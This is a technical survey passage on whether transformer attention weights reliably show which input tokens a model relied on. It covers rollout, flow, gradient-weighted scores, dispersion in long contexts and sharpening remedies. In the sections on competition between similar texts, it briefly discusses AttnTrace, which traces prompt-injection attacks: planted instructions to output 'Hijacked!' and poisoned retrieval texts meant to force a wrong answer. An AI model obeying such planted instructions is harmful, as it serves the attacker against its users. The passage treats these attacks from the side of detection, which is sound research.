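They set the transformed vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer, leaving attention sinks in place, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking of tokens in all four models. Multiplying the weights by length improved the ranking, and adding direction improved it more. They also report that in Llama-3.1-8B, for tokens after the first, weights alone explain 45% of the variance in $c_{ij}$, weights times lengths 58%, and weights times cosines 83%. These percentages only compare parts of a formula with the whole formula, so the removal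 test is better evidence. But that test removes hidden vectors, and a token's hidden vector may also contain information from other tokens.

### Mixing between layers

In the first layer, $x_j$ depends only on token $j$. In later layers, it also contains what earlier layers added at that position. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden vector in BERT. The token at the same position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share in 30% of cases. Average attention doesn't account for this mixing, because it counts a weight on position 5 as attention to token 5 in every layer.

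A hidden vector can still identify its token when most of its content comes from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original token from its vector in the last layer, and the map picked the right token out of the sentence 93% of the time.

Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the vector already at that position. Information can therefore stay at a position through every layer without any head attending to it. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) included the residual connection and the normalization step in its analysis, and found that attention to other tokens changes the vectors less than earlier work had assumed. The formulas for this kind of analysis depend on a model's architecture, so *Order-Level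 Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derived new ones for models that predict the next token.

That finding seems to conflict with the strong mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured. Small changes adding up across layers explain part of the difference. If each of 12 layers kept 83% of a position's earlier content, only 11% of the original would be left at the end. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brunner and colleagues' estimate had already fallen to 31% after one layer. The two studies also measured mixing in different ways.

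### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the attention weights over the heads of each layer, which gives one matrix $A$ per layer. Row $i$ of the matrix contains the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. To account for the residual connection, they assume that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector at the same position:

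$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together.

Take a model with two layers that has read "Snow closed roads". Suppose that at "roads", the second layer gives weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three positions. Suppose also that, after the residual step, the matrices of the two layers are

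$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.4 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rollout scores for "roads" are the last row of $\hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$. There are three routes from "Snow" to the final vector at "roads", one through each position after the first layer. The score of "Snow" is the sum over these routes, 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.225. This is more than twice its raw weight of 0.1, mainly because the vector at "closed" already contained some content from "Snow". The score of "closed" is 0.445, down from a raw weight of 0.8, and "roads" gets 0.33.

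Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the final vector. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "Snow", the three routes carry 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1, so its score is 0.45. The other two words get 0.7 and 0.55. Flow scores don't sum to 1, because each token's score is calculated separately, using the full capacity of the network.

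Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared each word's effect with its score. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, which fits the explanation that mixing makes attention in later layers less reliable. On a sentiment classifier, however, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 to 0.14 for all three methods.

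The models in these tests could attend in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder, where a token can only draw on earlier ones, both attention flow and rollout would favor the start of the text without a correction. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, confirmed this for language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They replaced words in 576 short prompts and measured the effect on the answer. In the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tested words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. For both flow and rollout, the average correlation with the measured effects was no higher than 0.37 on each of the nine datasets.

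The bias comes from the number of routes. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes to the final vector from the token just before it, but about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Even if each route carries very little, their sum gives early tokens high scores.

Jin and colleagues therefore score each token by its single best route. Each step in a route has a resistance of one divided by its matrix entry, and the best route is the one with the lowest total resistance. In the example, the best route from "Snow" goes through "closed" and has a resistance of 1/0.3 + 1/0.4, or about 5.8. The scores correlated with the effects of replacing words at 0.52 to 0.68. For comparison, the effects of two different replacements of the same word correlated with each other at 0.59 to 0.71.

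In 94 to 100% of the prompts, the best route from the word containing the answer to the final position was a single jump. When a model copies an answer from its context, mixing between layers may therefore matter less than Brunner and colleagues' results suggest. Even scoring each word by the largest head-averaged attention weight it received from the final position in any one layer did only 0.03 to 0.20 worse than the best-route score. But the prompts had at most 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues also didn't test rollout or flow with the correction for position that Abnar and Zuidema recommended.

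### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same head output when the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vector by more than one, and none of these corrections removes that problem. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* argues that the output does determine the weights when the number of tokens is no greater than the length of the value vector.

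Norm-based scores, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed value vector, can still rank tokens differently when the output is the same. Suppose three tokens have transformed value vectors with one entry each: 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first set gives norm-based scores of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6, so the second token ranks highest. The second set gives scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, so the third token ranks highest.

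Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output and call the result effective attention. These weights can be negative, so they cannot be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different adjustment that keeps the weights positive and summing to 1. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention only removes weights that cancel out completely, whereas vector length can also show that a weight has a small effect.

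### Weighting attention by gradients

A token can contribute a lot to a head's output without making the answer more likely. In the example with the comma and "refund", suppose the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the head's output is (0.5, 1). The comma's product then raises the score by 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.44. The product for "refund" lowers the score by 0.20 (0.80 × 0.5 − 0.60 × 1 = −0.20), even though "refund" contributes most to the head's output.

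Grad-ELLM, a method from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, uses this calculation. The score of token $i$ in one layer is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the token's value vector and $w_c$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output. The factor $\lambda_i$ takes the place of the attention weight. Huang and Chan found softmax weights too concentrated on a few tokens, so they rescale the query-key scores to run from 0 to 1 instead. They then combine the scores from several layers. On film reviews with a one-word answer, this took 0.32 seconds per review with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.31 for raw attention. Longer answers cost more because each output token needs its own gradient.

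To compare methods, Huang and Chan started from two existing tests that treat the score a method gives each token as a probability. The first test keeps each token with that probability, sets the embeddings of the rest to zero, and checks how well the model's prediction is preserved. The second removes each token with that probability and checks how much the prediction changes. They noticed that a method that gives generally higher scores keeps more text in the first test, which improves its result whether or not its scores are accurate. On film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores got 0.132 on the first test, while raw attention, which kept 17 words, got 0.052.

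They therefore fix the expected share of text retained before comparing methods, by raising all the scores to a power chosen so that the average score equals a target. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. They repeat the tests for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table averages this area over five datasets, and higher values are better. Raw attention means attention in the last layer only.

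| Model | Test | Raw attention | Grad-ELLM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Keeping | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing | 0.768 | 0.919 | 0.779 |
| Mistral-7B | Keeping | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Mistral-7B | Removing | 0.507 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Keeping | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Removing | 0.416 | 0.420 | 0.377 |

Raw attention is slightly ahead in every keeping test, and Grad-ELLM is ahead in every removing test. The only large gap, for removal on Llama-3.1-8B, comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, raw attention averages 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by combining whichever number of layers worked best for each model and dataset.

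Raw attention had mixed results in the same paper's other tests. Deleting words in order of their raw attention scores changed Mistral's answers more often than using any other method's scores. But several gradient methods consistently beat raw attention in two tests that froze the attention weights at their original values, so that removing a token changed only the content it supplied. Grad-ELLM scored below raw attention in both tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The results don't show that adding gradients reliably improves on last-layer attention, at least for short classification and generation tasks.

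### Raising attention directly

A position can also get high attention but have little causal effect. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a small transformer to predict a property of elliptic curves, a type of equation in number theory, from a sequence of 128 numbers. Konda measured a position's causal effect by replacing the model's internal vector there with the vector from another curve. In the attention head that Konda compared with these effects, position 11 got the most attention but wasn't among the ten positions with the largest effects. Position 31 had the largest effect but got less than 1% of the head's attention. The two measures did agree on position 13, which ranked second on both.

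To test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a clause, Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the attention logits of these function words in every head and layer. At the highest setting, attention at function-word positions five tokens back rose by 16 to 24%. This rise is modest given that adding 2 to a logit multiplies its exponential by 7.4. The reason is probably that the many function words in a text share the same total attention, so raising all their logits together gives each one less of an increase.

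The effects differed by model:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harmful, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at distances of 10–30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it accompanies the computation without controlling how well the model uses its context. In support, they inserted commas at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the target word's probability by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. They infer that function words help through what the model computes at their positions, not through the attention they receive. They acknowledge that part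 of the difference may be due to position, because they inserted the content words in random places.

Their other argument is weaker than they suggest. They gave the models several invented facts and tested whether each could retrieve the right name. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. This order fits the idea that attention limits retrieval, since attention falls off with distance fastest in GPT-2 and slowest in OPT. Yet they say the results contradict that idea, because attention falls off faster in LLaMA than in OPT. OPT's results across distances are better evidence against the idea, because its success rate rose from 36% to 84% as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens and attention fell. Even this evidence is uncertain, because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

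The intervention has other limits. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they report effects at distances of up to 90. They tested only base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and they call the two-seed result for LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary. They measure the effects in percentage points of "degradation", which the paper formally defines only for attention weights, so it's hard to tell how much the models' predictions changed.

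More fundamentally, the experiment tested whether extra attention to function words makes a model better, while an attribution only has to show what the model relied on. If a model already takes what it needs from a word, more attention to that word may not help, even if the original weight accurately measured its influence. The average effect could also be zero because individual predictions changed in opposite directions. The results are a good reason not to treat average attention as a measure of how well a model uses its context. They are weaker evidence about individual heads, because Dangal and Shakya added the same constant in all of them, and the effects of the other heads could have masked a benefit in a few.

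## Why attention spreads thin in long contexts

A head's attention weights at one position sum to 1, so the average weight is 0.01 with 100 tokens and 0.00001 with 100,000. A lower average does no harm if the head keeps most of its weight on the few tokens that matter, but the weight on those tokens often shrinks too. Researchers call this attention dispersion. One cause is that a longer context adds irrelevant tokens, each of which receives a small share of the weight. The other is that several texts in the same context can prompt the same output, so the weight is divided among them even if the context hasn't grown.

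### How length limits a single weight

Suppose that a head's attention logits at one position all lie between $b$ and $b + \delta$, so that their spread is at most $\delta$. No exponential in the softmax is larger than $e^{b+\delta}$, and the $n$ exponentials in the denominator add up to at least $n e^{b}$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$a_{ij} \le \frac{e^{b+\delta}}{n\,e^{b}} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

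Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this upper limit and a lower limit of $e^{-\delta}/n$ on each weight. If the spread stays the same, the upper limit is ten times lower in a text ten times as long, even for the most relevant token.

How much this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and measured the spread in each head. The table shows the limits calculated from their measurements. The last column assumes the same spread in a longer text.

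| Head in Gemma 2B | Spread $\delta$ | Largest possible weight, 4,000 tokens | Largest possible weight, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest spread | 2.28 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Average spread | 5.69 | 0.074 | 0.003 |
| Widest spread | 14.78 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

For the head with the widest spread, the formula gives upper limits of 656 and 26, which rule nothing out because a weight can't exceed 1. That head could still put 96% of its weight on one token out of 100,000.

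So some heads have to disperse at ordinary lengths and others don't. In Gemma 7B the narrowest spread was 0.09, so that head's largest weight was at most 9% bigger than its smallest, and its output was close to a plain average of the whole text. A head with a wide spread can pick out a single token, but it doesn't necessarily do so, because a few very low logits can also make the spread wide.

Averaging attention over these heads can change how tokens rank as the context grows, even when no logit changes. Suppose two heads give the relevant token a logit of 6 and everything else 0, while a third gives an unrelated full stop a logit of 12 and everything else 0. With 100 tokens, the relevant token has an average weight of 0.54 and the full stop 0.33. With 10,000 tokens, the relevant token has 0.03 and the full stop 0.31. Each head still ranks the two tokens as before, but their order in the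 average has reversed because the two useful heads have dispersed and the third hardly has.

Attention can be more concentrated than the limits in the table suggest, for two reasons. First, the spread tends to grow with text length, since more tokens mean more extreme logits. If the logits were independent draws from a normal distribution, the spread would grow with the square root of $\log n$, so a spread of 5.69 at 4,000 tokens would become about 6.7 at 100,000. The limit at 100,000 tokens would then be 0.008 instead of 0.003. Second, the limits apply to single tokens, while an attribution usually scores whole sentences. In a head with the average spread, a sentence of 30 tokens could get up to 69% of the weight in total at 4,000 tokens and 8% at 100,000.

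Veličković and colleagues also proved that dispersion is unavoidable in long enough texts for any transformer with a finite vocabulary. The embeddings come from a finite set, so they lie in a bounded region. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it stays within the region those vectors span. A feed-forward layer is a continuous function, which maps a bounded region of this kind to another bounded region. The queries and keys are therefore bounded at every layer, regardless of the length of the text, and so is the spread. So for any threshold above zero, however small, every weight falls below it once the text is long enough. The theorem covers heads that attend to the whole text with softmax at a fixed temperature (the number that divides the logits before softmax, normally 1). It doesn't specify how long the text must be, and for the widest head in Gemma 2B the limit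 only drops below 1 at 2.6 million tokens.

A model could postpone this dispersion by learning a wider spread of logits, but the magnitude of the query and key matrices limits that spread, and large parameters encourage overfitting. Training also does little to widen the spread, because once a head is sharp enough at the training lengths, the gradient that would push the other logits further down nearly vanishes.

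To study dispersion in a controlled setting, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head. Each input was a set of items, each with a random number between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the network had to name the class of the item with the largest number. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items.

| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
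|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The attention weights were concentrated on the largest item at the training sizes and approached a uniform distribution as the sets grew. Larger sets also made the largest item harder to distinguish from the runner-up, because the average gap between the two largest of $n$ random numbers is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of competition between items of similar value.

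### Competition between similar texts

Attention can divide between sources in a context that have the same effect. Wang and colleagues, whose *AttnTrace* method traces attacks that plant instructions in a context, give the example of an attacker who plants two differently worded instructions to output "Hijacked!", either of which would be enough on its own.

Their Proposition 1 concerns $m$ tokens that can each prompt the same output. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the logits of these tokens. If the highest of them has the logit $\beta$, each of the others has an exponential of at least $e^{\beta - \Delta}$. Counting only these $m$ tokens in the denominator, and dropping the rest of the context, gives an upper limit on the largest weight:

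$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

Wang and colleagues then limit $\Delta$ by how much the keys differ. The difference between any two of $m$ numbers is at most $\sqrt{2m}$ times their standard deviation, and the standard deviation of the logits is at most $\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{\lambda/d_k}$. Here $q$ is the query, and $\lambda$ is the variance of the keys in the direction in which they vary most. Together these steps give the proposition:

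$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\!\big(-\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2m\lambda/d_k}\,\big)}$$

If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is 0 and the limit is $1/m$, so ten identical tokens can each get at most a tenth of the weight. If the keys differ, the limit first falls as $m$ grows and then rises, because $\sqrt{m}$ in the exponent eventually outweighs the factor $m-1$. For example, if $\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2\lambda/d_k}$ is 0.5, the limit is 0.67 for 2 tokens, 0.35 for 10 and 0.33 for 18, but 0.60 for 100. The limit is high for large groups because their variance can be small even if one token is far from the rest, and that token can get most of the weight. The proposition is therefore informative only for a few tokens or for very similar ones.

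A relevant token can lose most of its attention weight even as the total weight on relevant tokens rises. If one token in a context of 100 has a logit of 5 and the rest have 0, that token gets a weight of 0.60. If copies of it replace four of the others, each of the five gets 0.18, but together they get 0.89. Each still has 148 times the weight of a token with a logit of 0, as the single one did.

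Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on HotpotQA with poisoned texts, which were written to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They replaced clean texts with poisoned ones, one for one, so the context length stayed about the same. The average of the largest weight on any poisoned token fell steadily as the number of poisoned texts rose. This fall is more convincing because a maximum over more tokens would normally rise. In a single example with ten poisoned texts, the keys of their final tokens also formed a cluster in the fifth layer, as the proposition requires. Wang and colleagues don't report the total weight on the poisoned texts, so we can't tell whether these texts received less attention overall or whether the attention was only spread over more of them.

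### Measuring dispersion with entropy

The largest weight describes only one token. Entropy summarizes how the whole of a head's attention is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

The entropy $H$ of a head's attention weights is 0 if one token has all the weight and $\log n$ if all $n$ tokens have the same weight. The effective number of tokens is $e^H$. In the example "The parcel weighs nine", the head's weights of 0.09, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03 have an entropy of 0.95, so its attention is as spread out as an even split among 2.6 tokens. A head with Gemma 2B's average spread must distribute its attention over at least about 14 effective tokens in a text of 4,000 tokens, or 338 in a text of 100,000.

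The maximum entropy of attention weights, $\log n$, grows with the text length $n$, so Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) divide the entropy $H$ by it in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. They call a way of computing attention completely dispersive if $H/\log n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows for every bounded sequence of logits, and they prove that softmax has this property. The result applies to very long texts, and a head with a ratio close to 1 can still give some tokens many times the weight of others.

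Measurements on real models confirm that heads differ. When Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in longer and longer lists, the entropy of the heads in its first layer rose, faster in some heads than in others. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, some heads had an entropy below 0.00001 throughout a text, while the entropy of others rose and fell from one segment to the next. In Llama, the same head could belong to either group depending on the text, so a list of sharp heads made on one kind of document may not hold for another. These figures are not directly comparable with entropies of ordinary attention weights because, to save time, Xu and colleagues computed them on a compressed version of attention, built from the extreme values of the queries and keys in each segment. Their algorithm as printed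 also leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which would make heads look sharper than they are.

Heads can differ in entropy and still favor similar tokens. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a text of 8,000 tokens with one fact hidden in it. Except in the first layer, the 1,024 tokens that one head favored most usually also received most of the attention of the other heads in the layer. The heads differed mainly in how many tokens they spread their attention over. The researchers therefore ranked tokens once for all 32 heads of a layer, which let them skip about 69% of the attention computation. The model averaged 90.2 on RULER, a set of long-context tests, compared with 89.5 with full attention. However, 1,024 tokens are an eighth of the text, and heads that favor the same eighth can still give the most weight to different sentences within it. This matters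 for attribution, which depends on identifying the sentence that contains the answer.

### Whether the model or the explanation suffers

If dispersion stops a model from using a document, a low attention weight on that document is faithful. The low weight is misleading only if the model still relies on the document.

Dispersion can harm the model. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a single head whose input contains one high-valued item and many copies of a lower-valued one. Once the weight on the high item is too small for the computer's number format to represent, the head's output is the same as if the item were absent. The network then gives the same answer with or without the item, so it is wrong in at least one case. They sketch an extension to deep transformers, where residual connections keep the item's vector intact but no later head can carry enough of it to the final position.

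The most detailed evidence from a language model comes from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read a collection of documents and a query and output the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. They split the output of layer 19, where the first digit is determined, into the part from the right document and the part from all the others. They also checked whether any of the layer's 16 heads gave its highest logit to a token of the right document. The results are for MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries.

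| Documents | Model names the right one | Length of its part relative to the whole output | At least one head ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 8% |

The layer's output shrank by only 36% over this range, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents. So when the model answers wrongly, low attention on the right document is a mostly accurate sign that the document contributed little to the layer's output.

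Combining the heads loses information that some of them still have. When Gollapudi and colleagues ranked documents by attention summed over all heads in the layer, the right document came first for 98% of queries with 500 documents, but for only 6% with 5,000. With 5,000 documents, the model was still right for 18.8% of queries, and at least one head was right for 33%. This is a good argument for choosing heads, but the 33% is an upper limit, because it counts a success whenever any head is right, and identifying that head in this test requires knowing the answer.

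The last column uses logits, which the softmax denominator does not affect, so its drop needs another explanation. Part of the explanation is probably competition, since the collection contains 24 documents per query that look relevant but aren't. With 500 documents, a typical query has none of its 24 in the context; with 10,000, it has all of them. A conventional search model built from the same base model fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it compares the query with each document separately. Much of the decline therefore comes from a harder task, and only the gap between 20.2% and 0.2% suggests a problem specific to attention. Gollapudi and colleagues also report that Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. This is close to the search model's decline and leaves little for dispersion to explain, though they present it as the same collapse.

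In the "Hijacked!" example, the model follows both instructions. Each instruction scores lower than it would alone, but the output is no less likely. It is debatable whether these lower scores are an error, since removing either instruction alone would change little. For someone looking for the attack, they are an error once an unrelated passage scores higher than the two instructions. Competition is thus mainly a problem for the explanation, and computing the scores on random subsets of the context is one way to reduce it.

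### Keeping attention sharp

Attention disperses because the temperature is fixed and the spread of the logits is bounded, so one remedy is to vary the temperature. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens their spread and sharpens the weights. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the highest logit, but in a long text that logit may belong to the wrong token, and the right one would then get no weight. Veličković and colleagues instead proposed an adaptive temperature, which falls as a head's entropy rises, according to a curve they fitted to examples. It raised the trained maximum-finding network's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The same curve didn't work well when they added it to Gemma 2B without fine-tuning, where a number can take up several tokens, but a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned with it did better on nearly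 all of 30 algorithmic tasks. They call the method ad hoc and stress that their theorem still applies to it.

A more common approach ties the temperature to length. For one token to get half of a head's weight while all the others share a lower logit, the gap between the logits must be $\log(n-1)$. That is 8.3 for 4,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. As *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also notes, any fixed gap eventually becomes too small. The method known as scalable softmax, or SSMax, therefore multiplies every logit by $s \log n$, where $s$ is a learned number. If the relevant token's original logit is higher than the others by $\Delta$, its weight becomes approximately

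$$\frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

With $s\Delta = 1.2$, this rises from 0.84 at 4,000 tokens to 0.91 at 100,000. With $s\Delta = 0.8$, it falls from 0.16 to 0.09. The scaling therefore keeps attention from thinning out only for tokens that stand out enough. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tables of data, describes a version in which each head learns its own $s$.

In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues give a reason for choosing $\log n$ over other functions. In their simplified model, every token has the same similarity $\rho$ to every other token and a similarity of 1 to itself, and the similarities are multiplied by $\gamma \log n$. As the text grows, the weights become uniform if $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, and each token attends only to itself if $\gamma$ is above that value. A scaling that grows more slowly than $\log n$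 therefore always ends in uniform weights, and one that grows faster always ends with each token attending only to itself. Real heads have separate query and key matrices and much more varied similarities, so the exact threshold shouldn't be taken literally. They also cite an analysis that treats the logits as random and arrives at $\sqrt{\log n}$ instead.

In BlockSearch, scaling with $\log n$ raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, close to the search model's 20.2%. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1, brought accuracy to only 2.5%. Even with $\log n$ scaling, the right document got only 1.9% of the attention in layer 19, up from 0.18%. A model can evidently recover most of its performance while the weights on the decisive text remain small, so a low weight alone isn't evidence that a source had no influence.

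### Giving irrelevant tokens exactly zero

Softmax gives every token some weight, and a million tiny weights can add up to almost everything. Vasylenko and colleagues replace it with a function called α-entmax:

$$a_j = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)\, z_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1, and every token below it gets a weight of exactly zero. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues mostly used α = 1.5.

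For the logits 1, 3, 2 and 0 in "The parcel weighs nine", α = 1.5 gives a threshold of about 0.59. "Parcel" gets 0.83, "weighs" gets 0.17, and the other two words get nothing. Adding a thousand more tokens with a logit of 1 would change none of these weights. With softmax, the same thousand tokens would lower the weight of "parcel" from 0.64 to 0.007.

The entropy of α-entmax weights can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens above the threshold. This limit is low only if few tokens are above the threshold, which α-entmax doesn't guarantee. α-entmax can also drop too many tokens, because the spread of the logits grows with length. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore added a learned scaling for each head, $\delta + \beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$, and called the combination ASEntmax. When they trained a language model with 120 million parameters to learn a separate scale for each head at each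 length, the resulting curves differed clearly between heads, and $\log n$ fitted many of them poorly.

They then trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether the models could find a short fact hidden in a longer text:

| Attention function | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Harder version, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
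| SSMax | 99.8% | 92.0% | 75.2% | 14.8% |
| α-entmax | 99.8% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| ASEntmax | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 25.4% |

The zeros alone helped little on the easier task at 16,000 tokens, where most of the improvement came from scaling. In another test, which involved matching keys to values, ASEntmax scored 95.3% on sequences about a thousand times longer than its training sequences, compared with 26.7% for SSMax and 3.0% for softmax. But no method could sort a list eight times longer than the training lists. All these models are small, and the results don't show how much a large model trained on long texts from the start would gain.

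*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports that another remedy, normalizing the output of each attention block, may reduce the loss of performance on algorithmic tasks. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) reviews others that either replace softmax with a function that cuts off at zero or put a gate on each head's output.

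Tokens still compete for a fixed total of attention weight under both softmax and α-entmax. Two tokens with the same logit get the same weight from α-entmax, and from softmax at any positive temperature. If the context contains five copies of an instruction with the same logits, each copy can get at most a fifth of the total weight.

### Models that no longer attend to everything

Several model families already depart from plain softmax over the whole text. Chen and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen and SWAN-GPT as scaling their logits with $\log n$, and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, as using its square. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the learned constant in the denominator. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also has altered attention, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that the changes need to be tested separately for whether they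 remove attention sinks and whether they improve retrieval. The same paper describes another kind of thinning, which attention weights don't measure. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an early layer's output becomes a shrinking fraction of what later layers read.

Other designs select some blocks of the text, then compute attention only within those. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared three such designs with full attention. All the models had 345 million parameters, a training length of 8,000 tokens and the same position encoding. The table shows how much the attention entropy of the same query tokens changed between contexts of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and how often the models found a single hidden fact.

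| Attention | Change in entropy | Fact found, 8,000 tokens | Fact found, 32,000 tokens | Fact found, 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.66 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| DashAttention | 1.03 | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.22 | 89% | 25% | 0% |
| HiLS | 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Native Sparse Attention and HiLS select a fixed number of blocks, which keeps their entropy stable. Yet at 32,000 tokens, Native Sparse Attention retrieved the fact far less often than full attention did, even though full attention had dispersed much more. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sparse designs to how they select blocks. As the text got longer, Native Sparse Attention ranked the block with the fact first much less often, while HiLS did so almost as often as before. Attention can therefore have low entropy and still be concentrated on the wrong block.

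Selection changes what an attention weight means as an attribution. If a head attends to 2,048 selected tokens, a single weight can be at most $e^{\delta}/2048$, whether the context has ten thousand tokens or a million. With a spread $\delta$ of 5.69, that is 0.14. But a token outside the selection has a weight of exactly zero because of the selector's scores, which aren't part of the attention weights. A passage can also influence the output by pushing another passage out of the selection, and its own weights don't reflect this.

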